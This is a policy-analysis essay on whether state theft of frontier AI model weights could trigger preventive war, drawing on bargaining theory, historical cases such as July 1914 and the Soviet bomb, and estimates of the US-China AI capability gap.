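A country about to build its first nuclear weapon comes closer than most to the large, sudden and foreseeable shift in power that the theory requires. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of countries that did not yet have the bomb. States attacked the programmes of Germany during the Second World War, Iraq in the 1980s and 1990s, and Iran during its war with Iraq. Governments also considered attacking the Soviet, Chinese, Pakistani and North Korean programmes, but did not do so.

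Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear programme if the two had already fought, if that country was highly autocratic, or if their foreign policy interests were very different. Any country's first bomb would greatly increase its power, so the size of the shift cannot explain why some programmes were attacked and others were not. The United States, for example, did not consider bombing Britain or France when they built nuclear weapons.

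A supporter of bargaining theory could reasonably reply that friendly states have little to bargain over, so a loss of relative power matters little to them. If so, the existing quarrel between two states would be as important as the technology that one of them acquires. But the statistics alone cannot distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that governments attack when they think a hostile country might use the weapon.

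Several of the attacks are also poor examples of preventive war. The Allies were already fighting Germany when they attacked its heavy-water supply in Norway, and Iraq was already fighting Iran when it attacked. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor was a preventive attack in peacetime, but it did not lead to war. A leading state may choose a limited strike, which the basic models leave out.

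### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is one of the most studied cases of preventive thinking. By 1914 German leaders believed they were losing ground to Russia. Russia planned to complete a large expansion of its army by 1917 and was using French loans to build railways towards its western border. In a war, Germany planned to defeat France quickly while Russia was still assembling its troops, so faster Russian railways could ruin this plan. That spring Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Germany should fight soon, while it still had a chance of winning.

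In June a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. In early July, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might fight to protect it.

In Fearon's reading, leaders in Vienna and Berlin could fear Russia's growth without expecting a Russian invasion. A stronger Russia could have pursued a bolder policy in the Balkans, and these leaders feared what its support for Slav nationalism would do to the Austro-Hungarian empire. Russia could not credibly promise that it would hold back once its army had grown.

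Fearon still doubts that this commitment problem produced the war by itself. At the start of the crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would let Austria-Hungary have its way, which a government determined to fight Russia would not have wanted. He concludes that fear of Russian growth made Germany much more willing to risk war, and probably combined with other causes, such as private information.

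Some scholars also treat the same crisis as an example of preemptive war. Baliga and Sjöström quote the strategist Fred Iklé, who held that each power mobilised and attacked mainly because it feared that waiting would let an enemy strike the decisive blow. They also mention the historian Fritz Fischer's argument that Germany wanted territory and commercial expansion. They take the long debate over his view as a sign that a government's motives are hard to establish.

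The preventive and preemptive accounts are compatible because they apply to different weeks of the crisis. Fear of Russia's future strength helps explain why Germany took such a large risk in early July. By the end of the month, Russia was mobilising, and German generals were counting the days they would lose by waiting. A leading state that takes risks to stop a rival's growth can therefore end up in a crisis where both sides see an advantage in striking first.

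Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, gives a more general account of what happened in Berlin. He sees the preventive motive as a link between a change in power and the outbreak of war. Its strength depends on domestic politics and on how fast leaders expect to decline, how far behind they expect to fall, how likely they think a later war is, and their chances of victory. On this view, decline is rarely enough to cause a war, because leaders in the same position can weigh these factors differently. Bismarck, who governed Germany until 1890, came to oppose preventive war. He compared it to "suicide for fear of death", in a remark that Tingley quotes from Levy's later work.

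Levy's list includes the chance of a later war, which Fearon's model does not require. German leaders in 1914 feared both a later war and a worse bargain, so the case cannot show whether fear of a worse bargain alone would have led them to war.

### The Soviet bomb of 1949

The Soviet atomic bomb is the obvious case of a rival using theft to catch up in a decisive technology. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium design in 1945, and the device the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was essentially a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved only one to two years, because Soviet scientists still had to obtain uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the four years between the theft and the test. Some American officials argued for war before the Soviet arsenal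 could grow, and in August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start one. The Truman administration disowned his speech, and NSC-68, its main strategy review that year, rejected preventive war. American planners doubted that their existing bombs could defeat the Soviet Union quickly, and they expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe in the meantime. This outcome is consistent with the bargaining models, in which peace is more likely when war would bring heavy losses and a quick victory is unlikely, but it also shows that stealing a powerful technology does not always lead to war. Timing mattered too, because Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, when the Soviet Union had already tested its bomb and an attack could no longer prevent it from getting one.

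### Domestic politics and misperception

Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* tests bargaining theory against the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* classes as a preventive war. Lake finds the theory useful but incomplete, because it neglects domestic politics and misperception. Leaders answer to parties, armies and voters, who may gain or lose from a war in very different ways. Leaders can also hold mistaken beliefs about an opponent for years.

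In the German case, a different chancellor or chief of staff might have judged the Russian threat less urgent, and the bargaining model cannot explain who held those posts. Governments also differ in how far ahead they look, and Ripsman and Levy, whom Tingley cites, think that leaders in democracies tend to have especially short time horizons.

Rationalists accept much of this. Fearon deliberately leaves out domestic politics, and writes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate name for his subject. He argues that researchers must state exactly what a rationalist explanation is before they can test it against psychological or domestic ones. He also thinks domestic politics often explains why governments treat a dispute as indivisible when money or land could settle it.

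Baliga and Sjöström add that the assumptions of a single actor and no misperception are simplifications that other researchers have since relaxed. Powell, for example, brings domestic politics into the same framework by modeling a governing faction that gains from victory. Their reply is less complete on misperception because, as they acknowledge, the models of it they have in mind do not include bargaining theory.

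These replies defend the theory as a way of identifying causes. They are less help in predicting whether a particular government will attack, because a model that can include any kind of faction or mistaken belief will fit almost any outcome. To make a prediction, an analyst would need to know who was in power, what they believed and what they stood to gain.

The earlier models can easily be extended to include a leading state that overestimates how much stronger its rival will become. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that war destroys a tenth of the stake, δ is 0.95 and the rival's chance of winning is 0.3 this year. If that chance will be 0.4 next year, the test value is 0.9 × (0.95 × 0.4 − 0.3) = 0.072, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so peace is possible. But if the leading state wrongly expects a rise to 0.5, it calculates a value of 0.158 and attacks. The rival would struggle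 to correct the mistake, because a rival that really was about to become much stronger would also play down the shift.

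## How far forward does stolen AI move a rival, compared with gradual diffusion?

A theft can take a rival no further than the leading state's best model, so the rival can gain at most the leading state's current lead. Recent estimates of the American lead over China mostly fall between three and nine months. A stolen model would therefore give China something it would probably build itself within a year. The gain would shrink as American companies built better models, unless China stole those too or learned how to make them. If AI sped up AI research, however, a few months of early access to a model could be worth much more.

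### How large is the lead?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In May 2026 Epoch reported that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Many leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed and some open models are American. Comparing the two countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine sets of problems in fields from mathematics to cyber security and put it about eight months behind. Two of the sets were not public, which matters because a model can do well on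 a public test if its training data included the questions.

A newer estimate, from Ahmed's November 2026 article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at three to six months. Ahmed reports that it may grow to nine as the United States tightens chip controls and American companies crack down on distillation.

Epoch AI's index can be used to convert these months into capability. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024; an earlier estimate was about 15. A four-month lead therefore equals about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12), or 5 points at the faster rate.

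| Estimate of the lead | Months | Points at 14 a year | Points at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models over open ones, early 2026 | 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| American models over Chinese ones, average since 2023 | 7 | 8.2 | 8.8 |
| American models over DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| American models over Chinese ones, if the gap widens | 9 | 10.5 | 11.3 |

Epoch measured the gap between open and closed models in points and found an average of 8, not 5. It compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Eight points is also a third of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The best score rises in jumps, so an average rate converts points to months only roughly, but the larger gap suggests that four months is a low estimate of what a thief would gain.

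Some measures make the lead look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test in September 2026, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The gap was about 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But a percentage gap on one test is weak evidence of how many months separate two models. When the best models answer most of the questions correctly, their scores can't differ much, and a few points may represent many months of work. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

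In a dispute between states, the lead in particular skills may matter more than the average lead. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that the best open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as an American model released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind in cyber skills.

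AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models that made unusually large gains in cyber capability in April 2026. Later tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 give some reason to doubt that they will. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a test of 41 software flaws, the best American models achieved the most serious outcome on about 20, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The tests were preliminary and few, but they suggest that a model can have a short average lag and still be far behind on the hardest tasks. On those tasks, a stolen model would add more than the average lag suggests.

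All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a company's best model may be unreleased. For example, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*, Epoch acknowledges that such models may make the true gap larger than its estimate. If a company held back a model for three months, a rival seven months behind its public models would gain ten months by stealing it, or 11.7 points at 14 points a year. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would offset part of this extra gain.

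### What the weights leave out

The number of copies a thief can run limits how useful a stolen model is. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If each country gave the same share of its chips to one model, and the United States could run 160,000 copies, China could run about 10,000. That might be plenty for finding flaws in an enemy's software, where a single success can matter a great deal, but it would do much less to raise the output of an economy as large as China's.

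China might not want to use all of its computing power for stolen models either. Its companies rent many of their best chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason not to run it on foreign-owned machines, because doing so might expose the theft. More electricity would not make up for those chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the supply of advanced chips and memory holds China back, even though it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States.

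The weights also do not include the data and practice tasks used to train the model. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then improve particular skills with specialised data and practice tasks (post-training). Qian cites an estimate that post-training used about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55 per cent by late 2026. A stolen model would work as well for the thief as for its owner, because it contains the results of both stages. But to build the next model, the thief would need its own data and practice tasks, and Qian describes the Chinese industry that supplies them as far less developed than the American one.

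Stealing a model also doesn't bring over the people who remember how it was trained. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic, according to Qian. Most of the leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still in the United States in 2025.

### Does stolen software escape the limits on copying weapons?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that espionage helps countries copy advanced weapons much less than people expect. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's *Dreadnought*, largely with its existing industries. China has found it much harder to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even though it had foreign technology to study from the start and drew on extensive cyber espionage.

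They give two reasons for the difference. Modern weapons are so complex that a small fault in one part can spoil the whole weapon's performance, so an imitator has to solve many of the same problems as the original designers. Much of the knowledge needed to solve them is also tacit, meaning that engineers and organisations have it from experience and it isn't written down. A country that steals the plans still has to acquire this experience, and may need almost as much time and money as the country that designed the weapon.

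Neither reason does much to prevent a thief from using a stolen AI model. Someone who steals the plans for an aircraft still has to build it, which is difficult, but a model's weights are the finished product, and a perfect copy performs exactly like the original. The thief needs engineers who can run large models, and China has plenty of them. The thief can then make more copies and pay only to run them.

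The argument works much better for the things around the model. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and a rival can't reproduce those machines from plans alone. Training methods also depend on tacit knowledge, although less so if the thief can also take code and experiment records. The Soviet Union faced a similar limit in 1945, when it had a detailed bomb design but no plutonium. China is in a better position with AI because it already has large data centres. A shortage of chips would limit how widely it could use a stolen model, but it wouldn't delay the first use by years.

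A capable model may also weaken the argument because, unlike a stolen aircraft, it could help the thief's engineers write training code, plan experiments and find mistakes. This could make up for some of the experience they lack. It is unclear how much, since the hardest lessons may come from experiments too large for the thief to run.

### How quickly a stolen lead fades

As a rough illustration, suppose that American and Chinese models both improve by 14 points a year, with the Chinese models seven months behind. China then steals the best American model, but the theft doesn't speed up China's own research. The table shows scores relative to the stolen model.

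| Months after the theft | Best American model | China's own best model | China's gain from the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8.2 | 8.2 |
| 3 | +3.5 | −4.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | +7.0 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 | +8.2 | 0 | 0 |

China catches up completely on the day of the theft and then falls behind again. After seven months its own models are as good as the one it stole, and the gap is the same as if the theft had never happened. In practice the gain would probably fade more slowly, because China could train the stolen model further or use its answers to improve its own models. But if the owner discovers the theft, it gets better at defending its later models.

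Repeated theft would prevent the decline. If China stole the newest American model every three months, it would never be more than three months behind, and its average lag would be a month and a half, or less than 2 points. Stolen training methods would also stay useful longer than a single stolen model, although they would become less useful as American researchers found better ones.

Whether a rival can keep stealing models depends on how well companies protect them. RAND's 2024 study sets out five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which is meant to withstand most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It concludes that defending against those states would require much more investment over several years. A company at a lower level might lose one model after another without knowing it, but if it noticed the first theft, it would have a strong reason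 to raise its defences.

### If AI speeds up AI research

The table is based on the assumption that a better model does not help a country build the next one faster. Suppose instead, again as an illustration, that the stolen model can triple the pace of AI research. American companies already use it and improve by 42 points a year, while China would keep improving by 14 without it.

- Without the theft, the American lead grows from 8.2 points to 22.2 in six months.
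- If China steals the model and improves just as fast, it stays level, so after six months the theft is worth 22.2 points.
- If a shortage of chips limits China to half the American pace, it is 10.5 points behind after six months. That is still 11.7 points better than without the theft.

The gain from one theft now grows with time, at least until China builds its own model with the same effect. If that takes seven months, the American lead will have reached 24.5 points by then. The lead is still seven months, but each month now equals three times as many points.

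Epoch's index does not yet show a change of this kind. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. If AI increasingly speeds up AI research, the line should eventually get steeper. The early signs might not appear in test scores, however, and companies may see them first in models they have not released.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, imagines how a theft might go in these conditions. The leading Chinese developer is about six months behind an American company and has much less computing power. Chinese leaders think they may be able to steal the company's weights only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that they may be unable to steal. In early 2027 they steal a model called Agent-2, which has tripled the American company's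 rate of progress in training methods. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage to the Chinese developer, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

In the scenario, China remains behind even after the theft, because the American company has more chips and soon trains better models. But China stays close enough that American leaders feel unable to slow down. The scenario is fiction written to explore where current trends might lead, so it is not evidence that a theft would have such effects. It is useful for finding the important assumptions. Its theft matters because the stolen model speeds up research and China has enough chips to benefit. A reader who doubts either assumption should expect a theft to matter less.

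### Distillation and open release

Distillation may already have moved China forward about as far as one theft would. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind, when the actual gap is six and a half months. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. On these figures, distillation has moved China forward by about six and a half months, or around 8 points on Epoch's index. This is a rough estimate, because skilful engineering and other factors also help Chinese companies make up for having fewer chips.

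Like repeated theft, distilling each new American model lets a developer keep its gain when the frontier moves, although the developer still has to wait for each model to come out and then train its own.

In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of four American developers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies think the Chinese authorities probably know about the practice and that it is one of the main strategies for developing Chinese models, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026). Anthropic made separate claims about seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million requests to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more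 than 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and more than 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

China's government rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Ahmed reports that several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. American companies may use similar methods, since the *South China Morning Post* has claimed that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to produce early training data. Bloomberg Intelligence attributes recent Chinese gains to growing expertise and better use of Chinese chips.

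Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in how people see them, but the American agencies make much the same claim. A more serious problem is that counting requests does not measure how much a model learned from the replies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly on the hardest cyber tasks. A student model can learn only from the answers its developer collects, and those may contain few examples of the most difficult skills. A thief who copied the weights would get those skills too.

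Efforts to stop distillation could therefore make theft more tempting. If they succeeded completely and the American lead returned to 13 months, a stolen model would be worth about 15 points, nearly twice its value with a seven-month lead. China would also have lost its main alternative to stealing. The United States may still be better off with the longer lead, but the case for protecting weights becomes stronger as other ways of catching up are blocked.

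Open release does less to help China catch up with the United States, because many of the best open models come from Chinese developers. It does more for states that cannot train such models. If they have the chips, they can download and run a model that is about four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's average, so theft would add fairly little. This could change if Chinese companies become less open. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights in late 2026, and that China's commerce ministry had proposed limits on the overseas use of "world-leading" models.

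None of these allegations is about stolen weights. By late November 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a state that stole weights would want to keep the theft secret, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb design Fuchs supplied.

### What a lead of months does to the balance of power

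Whether a few months matter depends on how AI affects p, the rival's chance of winning a war. In some fields, reaching a certain level of capability may be enough. A model that can break into a power grid is dangerous even if the other side has a better one. If p depends on reaching such a level, a theft only brings forward a rise in p that diffusion would cause anyway.

In the earlier example with δ at 0.95 and d at 0.1, suppose that reaching this level would raise p from 0.3 to 0.5. The test value is 0.178 if the rival gets there in one month by theft, and 0.167 if it takes seven months without theft. Both are well above the threshold of 0.1, so the leading state would attack in either case. A smaller rise in p could leave both values below the threshold, and then it would not attack in either case. The theft changes the leading state's decision only if the threshold falls in the narrow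 gap between the two values.

In other fields, a state's power may depend on how its AI compares with its rival's, as when one country's AI defends networks against another's. In those fields, a rival that stays seven months behind gains no relative power through diffusion, however good its models become. A theft would close the gap at once, a much sharper change than diffusion, but the gap would start to reopen as soon as the leading state built a better model.

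A temporary gain in power can still be dangerous. In models of war where the winner keeps the stake permanently, a rival that is strong for only a few months has a reason to fight during those months. The leading state could offer the rival a better deal, but could not credibly promise to honour it after regaining its lead. The rival can use this chance only if it turns the stolen AI model into military power before the model goes out of date.

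## Would the gain change the balance between nuclear-armed states?

A stolen AI model is unlikely to let a rival disarm or conquer a nuclear-armed leading state, because the leading state could still destroy the rival's cities. The model might help the rival in a dispute over something less vital, such as a border region, or early in a war over Taiwan. But governments act on what they think AI can do, so a government that wrongly believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail could start a war.

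Much of the debate is about future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them.

### The case that it could

Mitre and Predd, in a RAND paper from 2025, list five national security problems that AGI might create. Two of them concern power between states: the first country to build AGI might suddenly acquire decisive new weapons, or AGI might change the global balance of power more broadly. Fearon quotes the list in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND describes four abilities that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide:

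- military and cyber attacks that other states cannot defend against
- defences that can stop even a large nuclear strike
- explosive economic growth
- tools for manipulating an opponent's politics.

The abilities to attack and defend would matter most between nuclear powers. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, which strategists call second-strike capability. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could find and destroy an opponent's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. A state with either ability would have much less to fear from a nuclear war.

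A state that could disarm all its opponents would have a severe commitment problem. Governments that break treaties usually risk losing trade and allies, which makes their promises somewhat credible, but this state would have little reason to worry about those penalties. Other countries might be happy to let it build AGI and share in the wealth. But if it cannot commit to never using AGI against them, they have a reason to attack before it succeeds, according to Fearon's 1995 argument. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that AI could upset the balance of power badly enough for states to threaten sabotage against any country that tries to dominate through AI.

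States may also disagree about how strong each of them is. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong. A government also might not know that an enemy had already compromised its forces in a secret cyberattack.

### Why Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon considers both of these shifts too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He uses "AGI" for anything from current models to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on AI progress stopping soon.

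He starts from the fact that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat the enemy's armed forces before it could do the most harm to the enemy's population. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to force North Korea to give up its own. If such a large advantage in wealth and weapons achieves so little against North Korea, an advantage from AI should not achieve much against China or the United States.

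Fearon compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. Between nuclear powers, the rival's chance of winning, p, therefore depends partly on how much each government cares about the issue, and a better AI model does little to change how much they care.

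AI could overturn this balance only by enabling either a first strike that destroys all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A successful first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, computers and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. Fearon does not see how even a very advanced AI could reliably estimate such an attack's chance of success.

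To use invented numbers, if a strike had 1,000 independent steps that all had to succeed, and each was 99.9 per cent reliable, the whole strike would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent it would succeed 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation. A real plan would include backups for many steps, but its failures would also be linked, and the attacker would have to guess these figures.

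Even without AGI, the defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys, keeping bombers in the air, choosing launch sites at random or hiding weapons on the seabed. A cyberattack on its command system might disable its weapons for a time, but the attacker would then have to destroy them or overthrow the government before they worked again. Fearon thinks states can make even such an attack difficult by disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks and using randomised codes printed on paper.

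He is at least as doubtful about a perfect defence. Missiles that change course unpredictably and carry decoys could overwhelm a defensive system, and a state can deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. It could smuggle one into the enemy's country, as traffickers do with drugs, or send it into a port on an underwater drone.

One could always reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find the smuggled bombs or brainwash the officers who guard the codes. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is possible and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research immediately. He suggests instead that an AI could not foresee an attack route that a general chose by tossing a coin in private, or predict exactly how a complicated, unprecedented event would turn out.

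Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could not have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real risk. This is a fair objection to strong confidence about superintelligence. It is weaker for a stolen model, because the leading state would already have the model and could test it. The leading state could also use it to look for weaknesses in its own nuclear forces, and would have had longer to do so than the rival.

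Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike against nuclear forces, as states deploy them today, more likely to succeed. The threatened state would then hide its weapons or build more, and the resulting arms race could be expensive and dangerous. He still thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. AI could therefore increase the danger of preemptive war without giving either side a lasting advantage.

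### Where power could still shift

Fearon accepts that AI could matter a good deal in conventional war. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian forces. The first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might take territory from a country without nuclear weapons. It might even take territory from a nuclear power, if that country didn't value the area enough to risk a nuclear war over it.

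Taiwan is the most important example. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already threaten these forces and that the United States could protect its own missiles by moving and hiding them, as it does with nuclear weapons. But this takes time, so a sudden improvement in Chinese targeting could give China an advantage before the United States adapted.

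A one-sided advantage in cyber operations could have a larger effect. If one state could find every intruder in its own networks and disable its opponent's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would be much more effective for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic. If both states could break into each other's systems, neither would trust its own equipment, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

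Theft would be more likely to produce this second situation, since both states would have the model. A rival that couldn't break into the leading state's networks before might now be able to, but it would be vulnerable to the same methods. Fearon also guesses that once several states have AGI, it will favour defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit.

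The conversion lag limits all of these gains. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm, but factories must still build it and an army must learn to use it. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people and organisations with different interests. Fearon suggests that the largest military benefits may go to the state that uses AI to reorganise its defence industry, a task that depends more on competent government than on having the best model.

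He expects the worst security effects to come from individuals and small groups. AGI could help them make biological or chemical weapons, and he thinks that if it let anyone design a deadly infectious disease, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. It could also weaken trust in governments by making propaganda more effective. These harms would threaten both the rival and the leading state, so they would not necessarily shift power between them. A rival that had stolen a capable model would therefore have a good reason to keep it from spreading further.

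### Both positions in the bargaining model

Fearon and those who expect decisive weapons disagree, in effect, about p, the chance of winning a war, and d, the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons limit how far AI can change p on vital issues, and they keep d high. If he is wrong, a rival with AI could be much more likely to win a war, and the war could destroy much less of the stake.

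When states are very patient, the earlier test for preventive war implies that the leading state will attack if the share of the stake it can expect from a war now, plus the share its rival could expect from a war later, is more than 1.

The table applies this test to four cases with invented numbers. Each entry is a state's chance of winning multiplied by the fraction of the stake that survives the war.

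| Case | Leading state, war now | Rival, war later | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrents hold: p rises from 0.3 to 1, and war destroys half of the stake | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.85 | Peace possible |
| The rival gains a disarming strike: p rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and a later war destroys only a tenth | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1.16 | War certain |
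| A conventional war over a border region: p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and war destroys a tenth | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1.08 | War certain |
| The same war with a small nuclear risk, which raises d to 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.60 | Peace possible |

The top row shows that, as in the earlier test, if every war would destroy half of the stake, no shift in power makes war certain, even one that makes the rival sure to win.

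The protection disappears if AI makes a later war much less destructive. In the disarming-strike case, the leading state expects to keep at most 19 per cent of the stake if it waits. It therefore prefers to fight now, even though war would destroy half the stake, and it would still do so if war destroyed 70 per cent. The prospect of a highly destructive war today does not guarantee peace if the leading state expects its deterrent to fail later, so Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are especially important.

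The two border cases differ only in the risk of nuclear escalation. Suppose a nuclear war would destroy 40 times the value of the disputed region. A 1 per cent chance of such a war then adds 0.4 to d, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5. Small disputes may be relatively safe because even a slight chance of escalation can bring an expected loss greater than the territory's value. But if both governments are confident that neither would use nuclear weapons over the territory, nuclear deterrence gives them little protection against a conventional preventive war.

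### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AI matter more for stability than how close anyone is to AGI or what AGI would do. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm their country may attack, even if Fearon is right that the rival never could. Brundage warns in the same collection that a state in this position may feel it has to strike first.

How confident such a leader would need to be depends on how destructive an attack would be. Suppose that if AI can defeat the leading state's deterrent, the rival will be able to get 0.81 from a later war, as in the table. If AI cannot, a later war would destroy half of the stake and give the rival an even chance of winning, so it would be worth 0.25 to the rival. A leading state that can get 0.35 by fighting now will attack only if it puts the chance of losing its deterrent above about 71 per cent. If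 it could attack in a way that destroyed only a tenth of the stake and was just as likely to succeed, about 21 per cent would be enough. Uncertainty about AI is therefore more dangerous when leaders think they can attack without starting a major war.

Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because their dangers are obvious. Smaller or secret attacks may seem less dangerous, but they can escalate. He adds that companies and individuals shape beliefs about AGI more than the American government does, and that many have strong reasons to exaggerate its power to attract investment. A company trying to impress investors could therefore alarm a foreign government.

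Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI will lead to preventive war. Policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme might be impossible, since nobody knows whether cyberattacks would be enough. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

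The argument about disbelief may not hold for long. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump saying that whoever wins in AI wins. But they also note that his government has repeatedly loosened controls on advanced chip sales to China, which would be strange if it thought AI would soon decide the balance of power.

The practical obstacles seem likely to last longer. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Its author also doubts that either would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

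Rendall and colleagues still allow for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. AI could also contribute to a war that began over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

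### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

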